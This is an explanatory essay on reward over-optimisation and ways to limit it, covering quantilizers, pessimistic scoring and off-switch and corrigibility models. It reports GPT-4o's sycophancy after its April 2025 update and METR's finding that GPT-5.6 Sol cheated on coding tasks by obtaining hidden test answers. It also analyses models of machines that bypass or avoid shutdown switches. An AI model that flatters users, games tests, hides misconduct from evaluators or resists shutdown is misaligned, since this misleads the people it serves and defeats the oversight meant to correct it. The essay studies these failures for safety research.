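Some newer methods train the language model directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model, but they have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits these methods when GPT-4's judgements are used as the gold score. Correcting for a bias towards long answers did not fix the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

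Developers commonly subtract a penalty from the reward as the language model moves away from its starting point, to keep its answers close to the kind that the reward model was trained on. In Gao and his colleagues' experiments, the penalty worked much like stopping the training early. The gold score depended only on how far the language model had moved, so the penalty didn't produce better answers at the same distance. The researchers warned that this result might be sensitive to the training settings.

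Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the penalty can also fail completely when the reward model's errors have a heavy tail, like the typing mistakes in the register of heights. Suppose the starting model produces a certain meaningless answer once in a million attempts, and the reward model mistakenly scores it at 10,000, while other answers average zero. If training makes that answer appear once in a thousand attempts, the average reward rises from 0.01 to 10. The divergence is only about 0.006, roughly a thirtieth of the divergence from picking the better of two answers. The penalty would hardly increase, even though 999 answers in a thousand are no better than before.

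In general, the more extreme the error, the less often the language model has to exploit it to get a given average reward. If the errors are heavy-tailed, the average reward can therefore grow without limit while the divergence shrinks towards zero. Light-tailed errors don't allow this. If they are also independent of the answers' true utility, and that utility has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty enough will raise true utility to any level.

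Kwa and colleagues then examined two publicly available reward models and found that the scores mostly looked light-tailed, which suggests that the errors were too. They also searched for text that one of the models would greatly overrate. If 1% of answers used the best text they found, the average score would rise by less than 0.03, at a divergence of over 13, which is more than it takes to choose the best of 60,000 answers. So the failure they proved possible was probably not happening in these models. But they doubt that real errors are independent of quality and warn that future rewards may have heavier tails.

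More data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, argue that the best attainable improvement grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\, K)},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and $K$ is the largest divergence allowed. Their reasoning starts from a simple selection problem. As with the planner's noisy estimates, the best of 1,000 random draws from a bell curve is only about twice as far above the average as the best of ten. Since comparisons reveal nothing, in their model, about answers that nobody compared, the gain from extra comparisons grows just as slowly. If it were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, a developer with 1,000 comparisons would need a trillion to double it.

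The formula also suggests setting the divergence limit near $\log M$, since a much lower limit wastes some of the data and a much higher one risks over-optimisation.

Aouad and colleagues used between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, labelled by a gold model with 70 billion parameters, to test the prediction about data. The prediction fitted very well, though a plain logarithm fitted about as well for their smallest reward model. The square root fitted better for the two larger ones when the labels contained no noise. They leave tests with human preferences to future work, so the results concern one model's agreement with another, as in the 2022 experiments.

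Developers can also collect fresh comparisons during training and replace the reward model. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and his colleagues calculated that splitting reinforcement learning into $k$ rounds, each with a new reward model, adds $b\,d \log k$ to the final gold score, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from two to four. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, also reports that retraining slows over-optimisation but brings smaller gains each time.

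### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

People also like answers that agree with them. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind its chatbot ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users. The company published two explanations, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* on 29 April and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* on 2 May.

ChatGPT's users can click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down below an answer. OpenAI already used several sources of reward to train GPT-4o, and for this update it added one based on those clicks. This was reasonable to try, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. The new reward is also close to Hibbard's plan to reward machines for signs of human happiness.

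Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual tests on sets of prompts, and the results generally looked good. It also gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers, however, said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They worried about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy, the tendency to flatter people or agree with them too readily. OpenAI had discussed this risk for some time, but none of its usual pre-release tests checked for it. The company decided to rely on the favourable numbers rather than the testers' impressions.

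The release began on 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI reported that, as well as complimenting users, the model endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. By Sunday, 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

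OpenAI knew at first hand what it had added to the training, what its tests had found and how the released model behaved, but it had to infer why the model became sycophantic. In its first post, it stated as fact that the cause was too much attention to short-term feedback. It was more careful in its second. The update had also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and given it more recent data, among other things. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each of these changes had looked beneficial but that together they may have made the model sycophantic. It believed that they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a general effect.

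Training can start to favour flattery without anyone deciding that flattery is good. Suppose, in a hypothetical case, that a candid answer scores 8 on the main reward and 5 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If approval makes up 20% of the combined score, the candid answer wins by 7.4 to 6.6. At 40%, the flattering one wins by 7.2 to 6.8.

That mechanism is plausible, but OpenAI did not report testing it by training the same update without the thumbs data and checking whether the flattery disappeared. The evidence on the tests is firmer. OpenAI tries a new model on a small group of users and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which version they prefer and how much they use it. Those measures can reward flattery for the same reason as the new training signal, so they were unlikely to catch it. The expert testers, who used a different standard, did notice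 something.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It also said it would block a release over concerns about behaviour even if the user tests looked good. A sycophancy test would probably have caught this problem. The next problem may be one that no existing test covers, so the promise to act on concerns that nobody has yet measured matters more for it.

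### Passing the test without doing the task

A set of tests is a proxy, just as human approval is, even though a computer can run a program and check its output. Suppose someone asks for a program that sorts any list of numbers, and the tests try three lists. A program that stores the three correct answers and prints the right one passes every test, even though it can't sort a fourth list. Adding tests makes this harder, unless whoever writes the program can find out what they contain.

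In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported how much this can distort a measurement. It was testing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate its *50% time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

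METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a fault in the test environment, or uses a method the task forbids, instead of solving the problem as intended. In some attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol obtained information about hidden tests or expected answers. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated using the same software set-up.

The estimate depends on how METR scores those attempts. Suppose a model tries a task ten times and cheats on four of them. Of the other six attempts, three succeed and three fail. The model's success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success and 50% if METR discards the attempts that involved cheating. The choice of method made a much larger difference for GPT-5.6 Sol.

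| How METR scores cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discards the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | not reported |

None of these rules shows whether a model that cheated on a task could have solved it properly. Counting the attempt as a failure can underestimate the model's ability, while counting it as a success treats finding the answer as equivalent to working it out. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, and the resulting interval extends to more than five years of full-time work.

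METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged that the model was not far beyond its competitors, based on other test results and the general trend. OpenAI had supplied some of those results, and its communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post. METR says it changed none of its conclusions in response.

Training that rewards models for passing tests could encourage this cheating, but METR's evaluation measured the finished model and can't show what caused its behaviour. METR thinks the wording of the tasks and prompts also affects how often models cheat.

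Reducing the rate of cheating that evaluators detect may not solve the problem, because that rate is another proxy and would also fall if models became better at hiding what they do. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI could catch more serious problems too. It also approved of OpenAI's decision not to train the model on whether its written reasoning looks acceptable, since such training might teach the model to conceal its intentions. METR said it could become *more* worried if a later model showed much less misconduct, because outside testers can't easily tell whether a model is behaving better or just hiding its misconduct.

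### Whether language models have utility functions

Training a language model to score highly only makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely, so the model need not be trying to score highly. A model trained on the rewards for apologies may apologise out of something like habit, without representing the score or comparing answers by it. The flattery in GPT-4o doesn't require the goal of scoring highly either, because training can favour flattering answers even if the model itself maximises nothing.

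Evidence about a model's own preferences has to come from the choices it makes. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, presented 23 language models with pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. The models had to say which of the two they preferred. The researchers repeated the questions with the options in both orders, then looked for a utility function that would predict the answers. They allowed for inconsistency by giving each outcome $x$ a bell curve of possible utilities, with mean $\mu_x$ and variance $\sigma_x^2$, so that

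$$P(x \text{ preferred to } y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right).$$

Larger models' choices fitted a utility function better. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a preference cycle like the one that lets a trader collect pennies. Larger models also valued lotteries closer to their expected utility. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option to which they assigned the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

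Some of the fitted values were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues stress that these preferences are not the scores of the reward model used in training. Developers presumably never intended the model to have these preferences.

Bales's point that any behaviour maximises *some* utility function has less force here, because a function fitted to some of a model's answers also predicted others. This is evidence of a pattern in the answers, but it doesn't show that the same function governs what the model does elsewhere. Mazeika has since agreed, in an online discussion, that the models do not have a single utility function, and said that letting them reason before answering brought the exchange rates between lives much closer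 to equal.

Other researchers doubt that a single ranking explains even the answers to simple questions. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, repeatedly asked seven models to compare jokes, the populations of cities, the half-lives of atoms, and people whom a runaway car might kill. If a single ranking with the same kind of noise for every item produced the answers, a model that picks A over B 60% of the time and B over C 70% of the time should pick A over C at least 70% of the time. The models broke this rule more than such noise could explain, even when the researchers kept the wording and order of the questions fixed.

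Chawla and colleagues suggest that each model draws on several consistent rankings. Suppose a model uses three rankings equally often: A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. It will then prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each two times in three, just as majority votes on a board of three can form a cycle. A mixture of rankings often predicted the models' answers better than a single ranking, though one ranking was enough for eight of the 28 combinations of model and task.

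The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Mazeika and colleagues let the noise differ between outcomes, and uneven noise can break the 70% rule without any change in the underlying ranking. But it cannot produce a lasting cycle, because the outcome with the higher mean is always chosen more often. Chawla and colleagues did find cycles. One model chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. However, all seven models they tested were fairly small, and Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models are more consistent.

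Even a consistent ranking might not influence what a model does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities to the choices of seven models and used them to predict 94% of the choices left out of the fitting. They then asked each model to write essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations for a competition. If the entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Three other language models judged the entries without knowing which outcome was at stake.

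| What the researchers compared | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Plea for extra effort against no plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause against no cause | 40.5% |

The first result, from 8,400 pairs of texts, is indistinguishable from chance. The others show that the models could write better or worse when the prompt gave them a reason to, and that the judges could tell the difference, so the tasks probably left room for improvement. The poorer work for harmful causes also shows that mentioning a consequence in the prompt can affect quality. But Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, so this effect may not come from the models' own rankings.

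A model might still act on its preferences when choosing between outcomes, rather than when deciding how hard to work. Zhou and Ackerman mention a study by Slama and colleagues (2026) in which models' stated preferences matched their advice about donations and their refusals of requests. In that study, too, preferences had mixed or no effects on how well the models performed tasks.

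## Maximising less: quantilizers and uncertain objectives

A developer who can't find a better proxy can still change how a machine uses the existing one. The machine could pursue a high score less aggressively, or treat the score as uncertain evidence of what people want.

The simplest way to pursue a score less aggressively is *satisficing*, which means accepting any option that meets a threshold. Suppose the owner of a share-trading machine asks it for a profit of at least $10,000 rather than the largest possible profit. Thousands of ordinary trades would achieve this, but so would betting on a market crash and then causing one, and the threshold gives the machine no reason to prefer the ordinary trades. The machine might also build a second machine that maximises profit, since that would be a very effective way to meet the threshold. Capping the utility of profit at $10,000 has a similar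 weakness, because a maximiser would still look for the plan most certain to reach the cap, perhaps one that stops anybody from interfering.

### Choosing at random from the best actions

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed an alternative called a *quantilizer*, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. It starts from a base distribution over actions that its designers trust, such as the probability that a human trader would make each trade. The quantilizer ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction $q$ of the distribution, and picks one of them at random in proportion to their base probabilities. If $q$ is 1, it imitates the traders. As $q$ approaches zero, it becomes a maximiser restricted to actions a trader might take.

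Let $D(a)$ be the probability of action $a$ in the base distribution and $Q(a)$ the probability that the quantilizer picks it. The probabilities in the top fraction add up to $q$ and now have to add up to 1, so the quantilizer divides each of them by $q$. It never picks any other action. (If an action straddles the cut-off, only part of its probability counts.) Therefore

$$Q(a) \le \frac{D(a)}{q}.$$

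Now let $c(a)$ be any harm that the utility function leaves out, with $c(a)$ never below zero. Multiplying both sides by $c(a)$ and adding up over all actions gives

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \le \frac{1}{q} \sum_a D(a)\,c(a).$$

The quantilizer's expected harm is at most $1/q$ times that of the base distribution. If human traders cause a disaster once in a million trades and $q$ is 0.01, the quantilizer's risk is at most one in 10,000 per trade. This limit holds even if the designers don't know which trades are disastrous. A satisficer has no such limit, because it can choose any action that meets its threshold, however unusual.

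Taylor also showed that no other rule with the same limit on harm achieves a higher expected utility. All the harm might come from a single action, so a rule stays within the limit for every possible harm only if it never makes any action more than $1/q$ times as likely as before. Under this restriction, a rule maximises expected utility by raising the probabilities of the top actions as far as allowed, which is what a quantilizer does.

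This restriction is stricter than a penalty on divergence, because it applies to each action separately. Under that penalty, training could make the overrated meaningless answer in the earlier example a thousand times as common while barely increasing the penalty. A quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ could make it at most a hundred times as common.

### How small the fraction should be

A smaller $q$ raises the score but weakens the guarantee. Suppose the scores of ordinary trades follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. One trade in a million causes a disaster that loses 10,000 units, and the scores exclude this loss. The hidden loss averages 0.01 per ordinary trade and at most $0.01/q$ per quantilized trade.

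| $q$ | Average score | Highest possible risk of disaster | Guaranteed average true utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 | −0.01 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 1 in 100,000 | 1.65 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 1 in 10,000 | 1.67 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 1 in 1,000 | −6.63 |

Each row after the first allows ten times as much risk as the one before, and the score rises by less each time. The best guarantee here comes from a $q$ between 0.1 and 0.01, but the designers could find that value only if they knew the size of the hidden loss.

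For some tasks, no value of $q$ makes a quantilizer both useful and safe. If only one in a billion of the plans in the base distribution would cure a disease, a quantilizer with a $q$ of 0.01 will pick such a plan at most once in ten million attempts. To pick one reliably, it would need a $q$ of about one in a billion. The limit on harm would then be a billion times the base level, which gives no protection against a disaster that one in a million ordinary plans would cause.

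### When the base distribution is unsafe

The strength of the guarantee depends on how safe the base distribution is. If human traders cause a crash once in a hundred trades, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ may cause one on every trade.

The people whose behaviour makes up the distribution can also change it. A discussion under the essay *When to use quantilization* considers a school that hires at random from the teachers whose pupils have the best test scores. This works if only a few teachers inflate their scores. But if teachers learn how the school hires, they may all start teaching to the test, and then nothing limits how misleading the scores can be.

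A less obvious problem arises if ordinary actions have large hidden benefits as well as hidden harms. Suppose half of all ordinary trades do 1,000 units of unnoticed good and the other half do 1,000 units of unnoticed harm, so human traders do no harm on balance. If the top 1% of trades are all harmful, the quantilizer does 1,000 units of harm with every trade.

In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) proves that if hidden effects can be good or bad without limit, only exact imitation offers any guarantee. If the harms are limited but the benefits aren't, either imitating or maximising gives the best guarantee. So quantilizing is the right choice mainly when an action can turn out much worse than its score suggests but not much better. *When to use quantilization* expresses doubt that this holds for a machine with a fully general task, whose actions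 could have complicated long-term effects, and leaves open whether it holds for narrower tasks.

### Repeated choices

A limit on each choice does not impose the same limit on a series of choices. Suppose a crash requires three particular trades in a row, and human traders make each of them 1% of the time. They will make all three once in a million attempts. If each trade makes up the top 1% of options at its step, ranked by the quantilizer's utility function, a quantilizer with a $q$ of 0.01 will make all three every time.

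It could avoid this by quantilizing whole sequences of trades, so that the original limit applies to the entire sequence. But this gives up most of the benefit. Over 100 independent trades with the bell curve above, choosing each trade from the top 1% adds about 267 units to the total score. Choosing the whole sequence from the top 1% of sequences adds only about 27, because good and bad trades mostly cancel out in an ordinary sequence.

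*Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilizing to series of decisions by assuming that the harm from each decision doesn't depend on the others. Under this assumption, a computer can find the best policy in a reasonable time. The three trades break the assumption, since each is harmless without the others.

### Quantilizers in practice

The reference page *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. But language models have made rough versions easy to build, because a model supplies a base distribution of human-like answers. As *Explained simply quantilizers* suggests, a developer can sample many answers and choose at random from those with the highest scores.

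Best-of-$n$ selection limits optimisation in a similar way to a quantilizer. An answer can't be chosen unless it appears among the $n$ samples, so selection can make it at most $n$ times as likely as it would be in a single sample. Choosing the best of 100 therefore has the same limit as a quantilizer with a $q$ of 0.01. Yet in OpenAI's experiments with reward models, best-of-$n$ selection with large $n$ made answers worse. The limit keeps very rare disasters unlikely, but it doesn't prevent a moderate fall in quality when errors are common.

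Carey tested quantilizers in three games, each with a faulty proxy. A car stuck between two hills had to reach a finishing line, but the proxy rewarded it for being far to the right. A one-legged robot had to hop forward without falling, but the proxy rewarded it for leaning forward. In video pinball, the proxy was the ordinary score, which a player can inflate by trapping the ball between two bumpers. People supplied 901 example games for the car, 3,835 for the robot and 380 for pinball. The quantilizers were networks trained to imitate the examples with the highest proxy scores.

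The maximisers exploited the proxy in all three games. The car stayed on the right-hand hill, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball player trapped the ball. The quantilizers did better than the maximisers every time, but only the robot with a $q$ of 0.01 did much better than an imitator. The quantilizers did somewhat worse than an imitator in the other two games, including pinball, the only game with a theoretical guarantee.

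These results come from five training runs per method in simple games, and a small $q$ leaves few examples to learn from. The top 1% of examples is about 38 attempts for the robot and would be about four games for pinball. The experiments support quantilizing over maximising a bad proxy, but they don't show that quantilizing usually improves on copying people.

Later work uses *soft* best-of-$n$ instead of a sharp cut-off. It selects each answer with probability proportional to $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is the answer's score. If two answers score 3 and 2, the higher-scoring one has a 73% chance of being selected when $\beta$ is 1 and a 99% chance when $\beta$ is 5. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) adds a variant that draws the number of samples at random, so the developer has one setting to choose instead of two.

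*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested soft selection on models that control robots, with 75 candidate actions at a time. Without selection, the robots completed 43.8% of tasks safely. Soft selection raised this by about eight or nine percentage points at its better settings, but a $\beta$ of 0.5 lost most of the gain because it used the scores too little. No setting was best for every kind of error, and the paper calls the method a modest mitigation.

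### A machine that isn't sure what people want

A quantilizer acts on its score without checking with a person first. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) study a robot that can check. It tries to maximise a person's utility but doesn't know exactly what that is. It can act at once, bypassing her off switch, or switch itself off, which gives her a utility of 0. It can also propose the action and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off.

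Suppose the robot thinks the action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to her and a 40% chance of being worth −10, and she knows which it is.

$$\text{Act: } 0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times (-10) = 2$$

$$\text{Switch off: } 0$$

$$\text{Ask: } 0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 0 = 6$$

The robot does best to ask the human, because she will allow the action only if it is good. A robot with a fixed goal has no such reason to leave its off switch alone. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the paper, points out that even a robot told to fetch coffee has a reason to stay switched on, since it can't fetch anything when switched off.

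Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that asking is never worse than the alternatives if the person always chooses what is best for her, and that it is strictly better if the robot also thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. A satisficer with a threshold of 1 would have no reason to ask, because acting at once is already worth 2.

The result changes if she makes mistakes. If she makes the wrong choice with probability $e$, asking is worth

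$$0.6(1-e) \times 10 + 0.4e \times (-10) = 6 - 10e.$$

This falls to 2 when $e$ is 40%, which is also the robot's chance of being wrong if it acts without asking. If the robot were 95% sure that the action was good, it would ask only if she was wrong less than 5% of the time. If it were completely sure, it would bypass her if she had any chance of making a mistake.

Sometimes a robot should not let a person switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler a big red off switch. They also consider people who make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, and again find that the robot is more willing to defer the more uncertain it is and the more reliable the person is. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a robot that learns a person's preferences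 from what she communicates: unless she is fully rational, the robot will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain.

Making the robot as uncertain as possible about what its user wants doesn't solve the problem, because the robot would then ignore good evidence about her preferences. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this makes it less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. The uncertainty also may not last, since a robot that learns from its user's choices should become more confident over time.

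The model also assumes that the robot can learn about her preferences only by asking. Suppose she errs 10% of the time, which makes asking worth 5. Suppose also that the robot could run a test that shows for certain whether the action is good. Disabling the switch, running the test and then deciding would be worth 6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention this kind of incentive as an important limitation.

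### When the right objective is missing

Uncertainty makes a machine defer only if some of the possibilities it considers favour stopping. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) describes a machine that chooses between a safe job worth 1 and a risky job worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, depending on what a person wants. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error that makes the machine count the −50 as +54. A machine with the error is still uncertain about what the person wants, but it values the risky job at either 2 or 54, both more than the safe job's 1, so it takes the risky job whatever the person tells it.

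In 5% of cases the machine has the error and the risky job is in fact worth −50. Averaged over all cases, the loss is 2.5, which is more than the most she could gain from the job. Adding an off switch doesn't help, because the faulty machine calculates that obeying it would lead to a loss.

She does better if the machine's code forces it to shut down on command, whatever outcome it predicts. She can then order the safe job and press the switch if the machine starts the risky one.

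$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0 = 0.9$$

But if the faulty machine can find a route that avoids the switch, it will take that route, and the loss will again be 50. A large reward for shutting down would make the machine shut down even when nothing was wrong. The reward could instead equal exactly what the machine expected to gain by carrying on. The machine would then not interfere with the switch if avoiding it meant a slight net loss, but it would if the switch contained parts it could use.

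Smitha Milli and colleagues proved that a machine with accurate beliefs does no harm on average when it overrides a person's instructions. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) reports a debate about whether such overriding is a feature or a bug. It is a feature in the toddler's car, but Carey argues that people need an off switch for when everything else has failed, including the machine's beliefs. *Human Control* (2023) similarly notes that inaccurate starting beliefs can stop instructions from correcting important errors.

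These objections favour a shutdown mechanism that works even if the rest of the machine is wrong. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function can meet five standard criteria for accepting correction in every environment where the agent could be shut down or could tamper with its own rewards. The paper proposes separate rewards in strict order of priority, so that the agent considers its task only after satisfying the safety rewards. These then work much like side constraints, but someone still has to write them correctly.

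### Choosing by a cautious estimate

Asking a person about every answer a language model writes would be far too slow. The developer can instead lower the scores of answers that the reward model is unsure about, an approach called *pessimism*. If a score has mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives the cautious score

$$\mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta},$$

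where $\beta$ is now the strength of the penalty on divergence. Suppose $\beta$ is 1. An answer with a mean of 9 and a variance of 8 gets 5, while one with a mean of 7 and a variance of 1 gets 6.5, so the second answer wins.

Another way to be cautious is to train several models and use the lowest of their estimates, as *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) does. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) instead uses the lower end of a confidence interval. It proves that the chosen answer's shortfall from the best one shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the amount of data, so four times as much data halves the shortfall.

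Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measure uncertainty by how unfamiliar an answer is. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal activity on typical answers. The network predicts badly when an answer is unusual, and they subtract a multiple of its error from the score. To test the method, they had a three-billion-parameter language model write up to 512 answers to each question and checked whether the selected answer was correct. They trained the small network only on questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The table shows accuracy when choosing from 512 answers.

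| Questions | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

With the reward model alone, accuracy on GSM8K peaked at 79.3% and then fell as the number of answers grew. The penalty prevented most of that fall. But on the other two sets, ignoring the reward model and picking the most typical answer worked better than combining typicality with the reward model. The reward model was evidently a poor guide to those questions, so much of the improvement may have come from relying on it less. This resembles Carey's finding that imitation is hard to beat when the proxy is bad.

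The penalty also lowers the score of an unusual answer whether it is a trick or a new idea, so it may reject the same rare solutions that a quantilizer would miss. And it can't correct the reward model's mistakes about common answers. If the reward model overrates apologies and the language model often apologises, the small network will have been trained on many apologies, and the penalty will barely change their scores.
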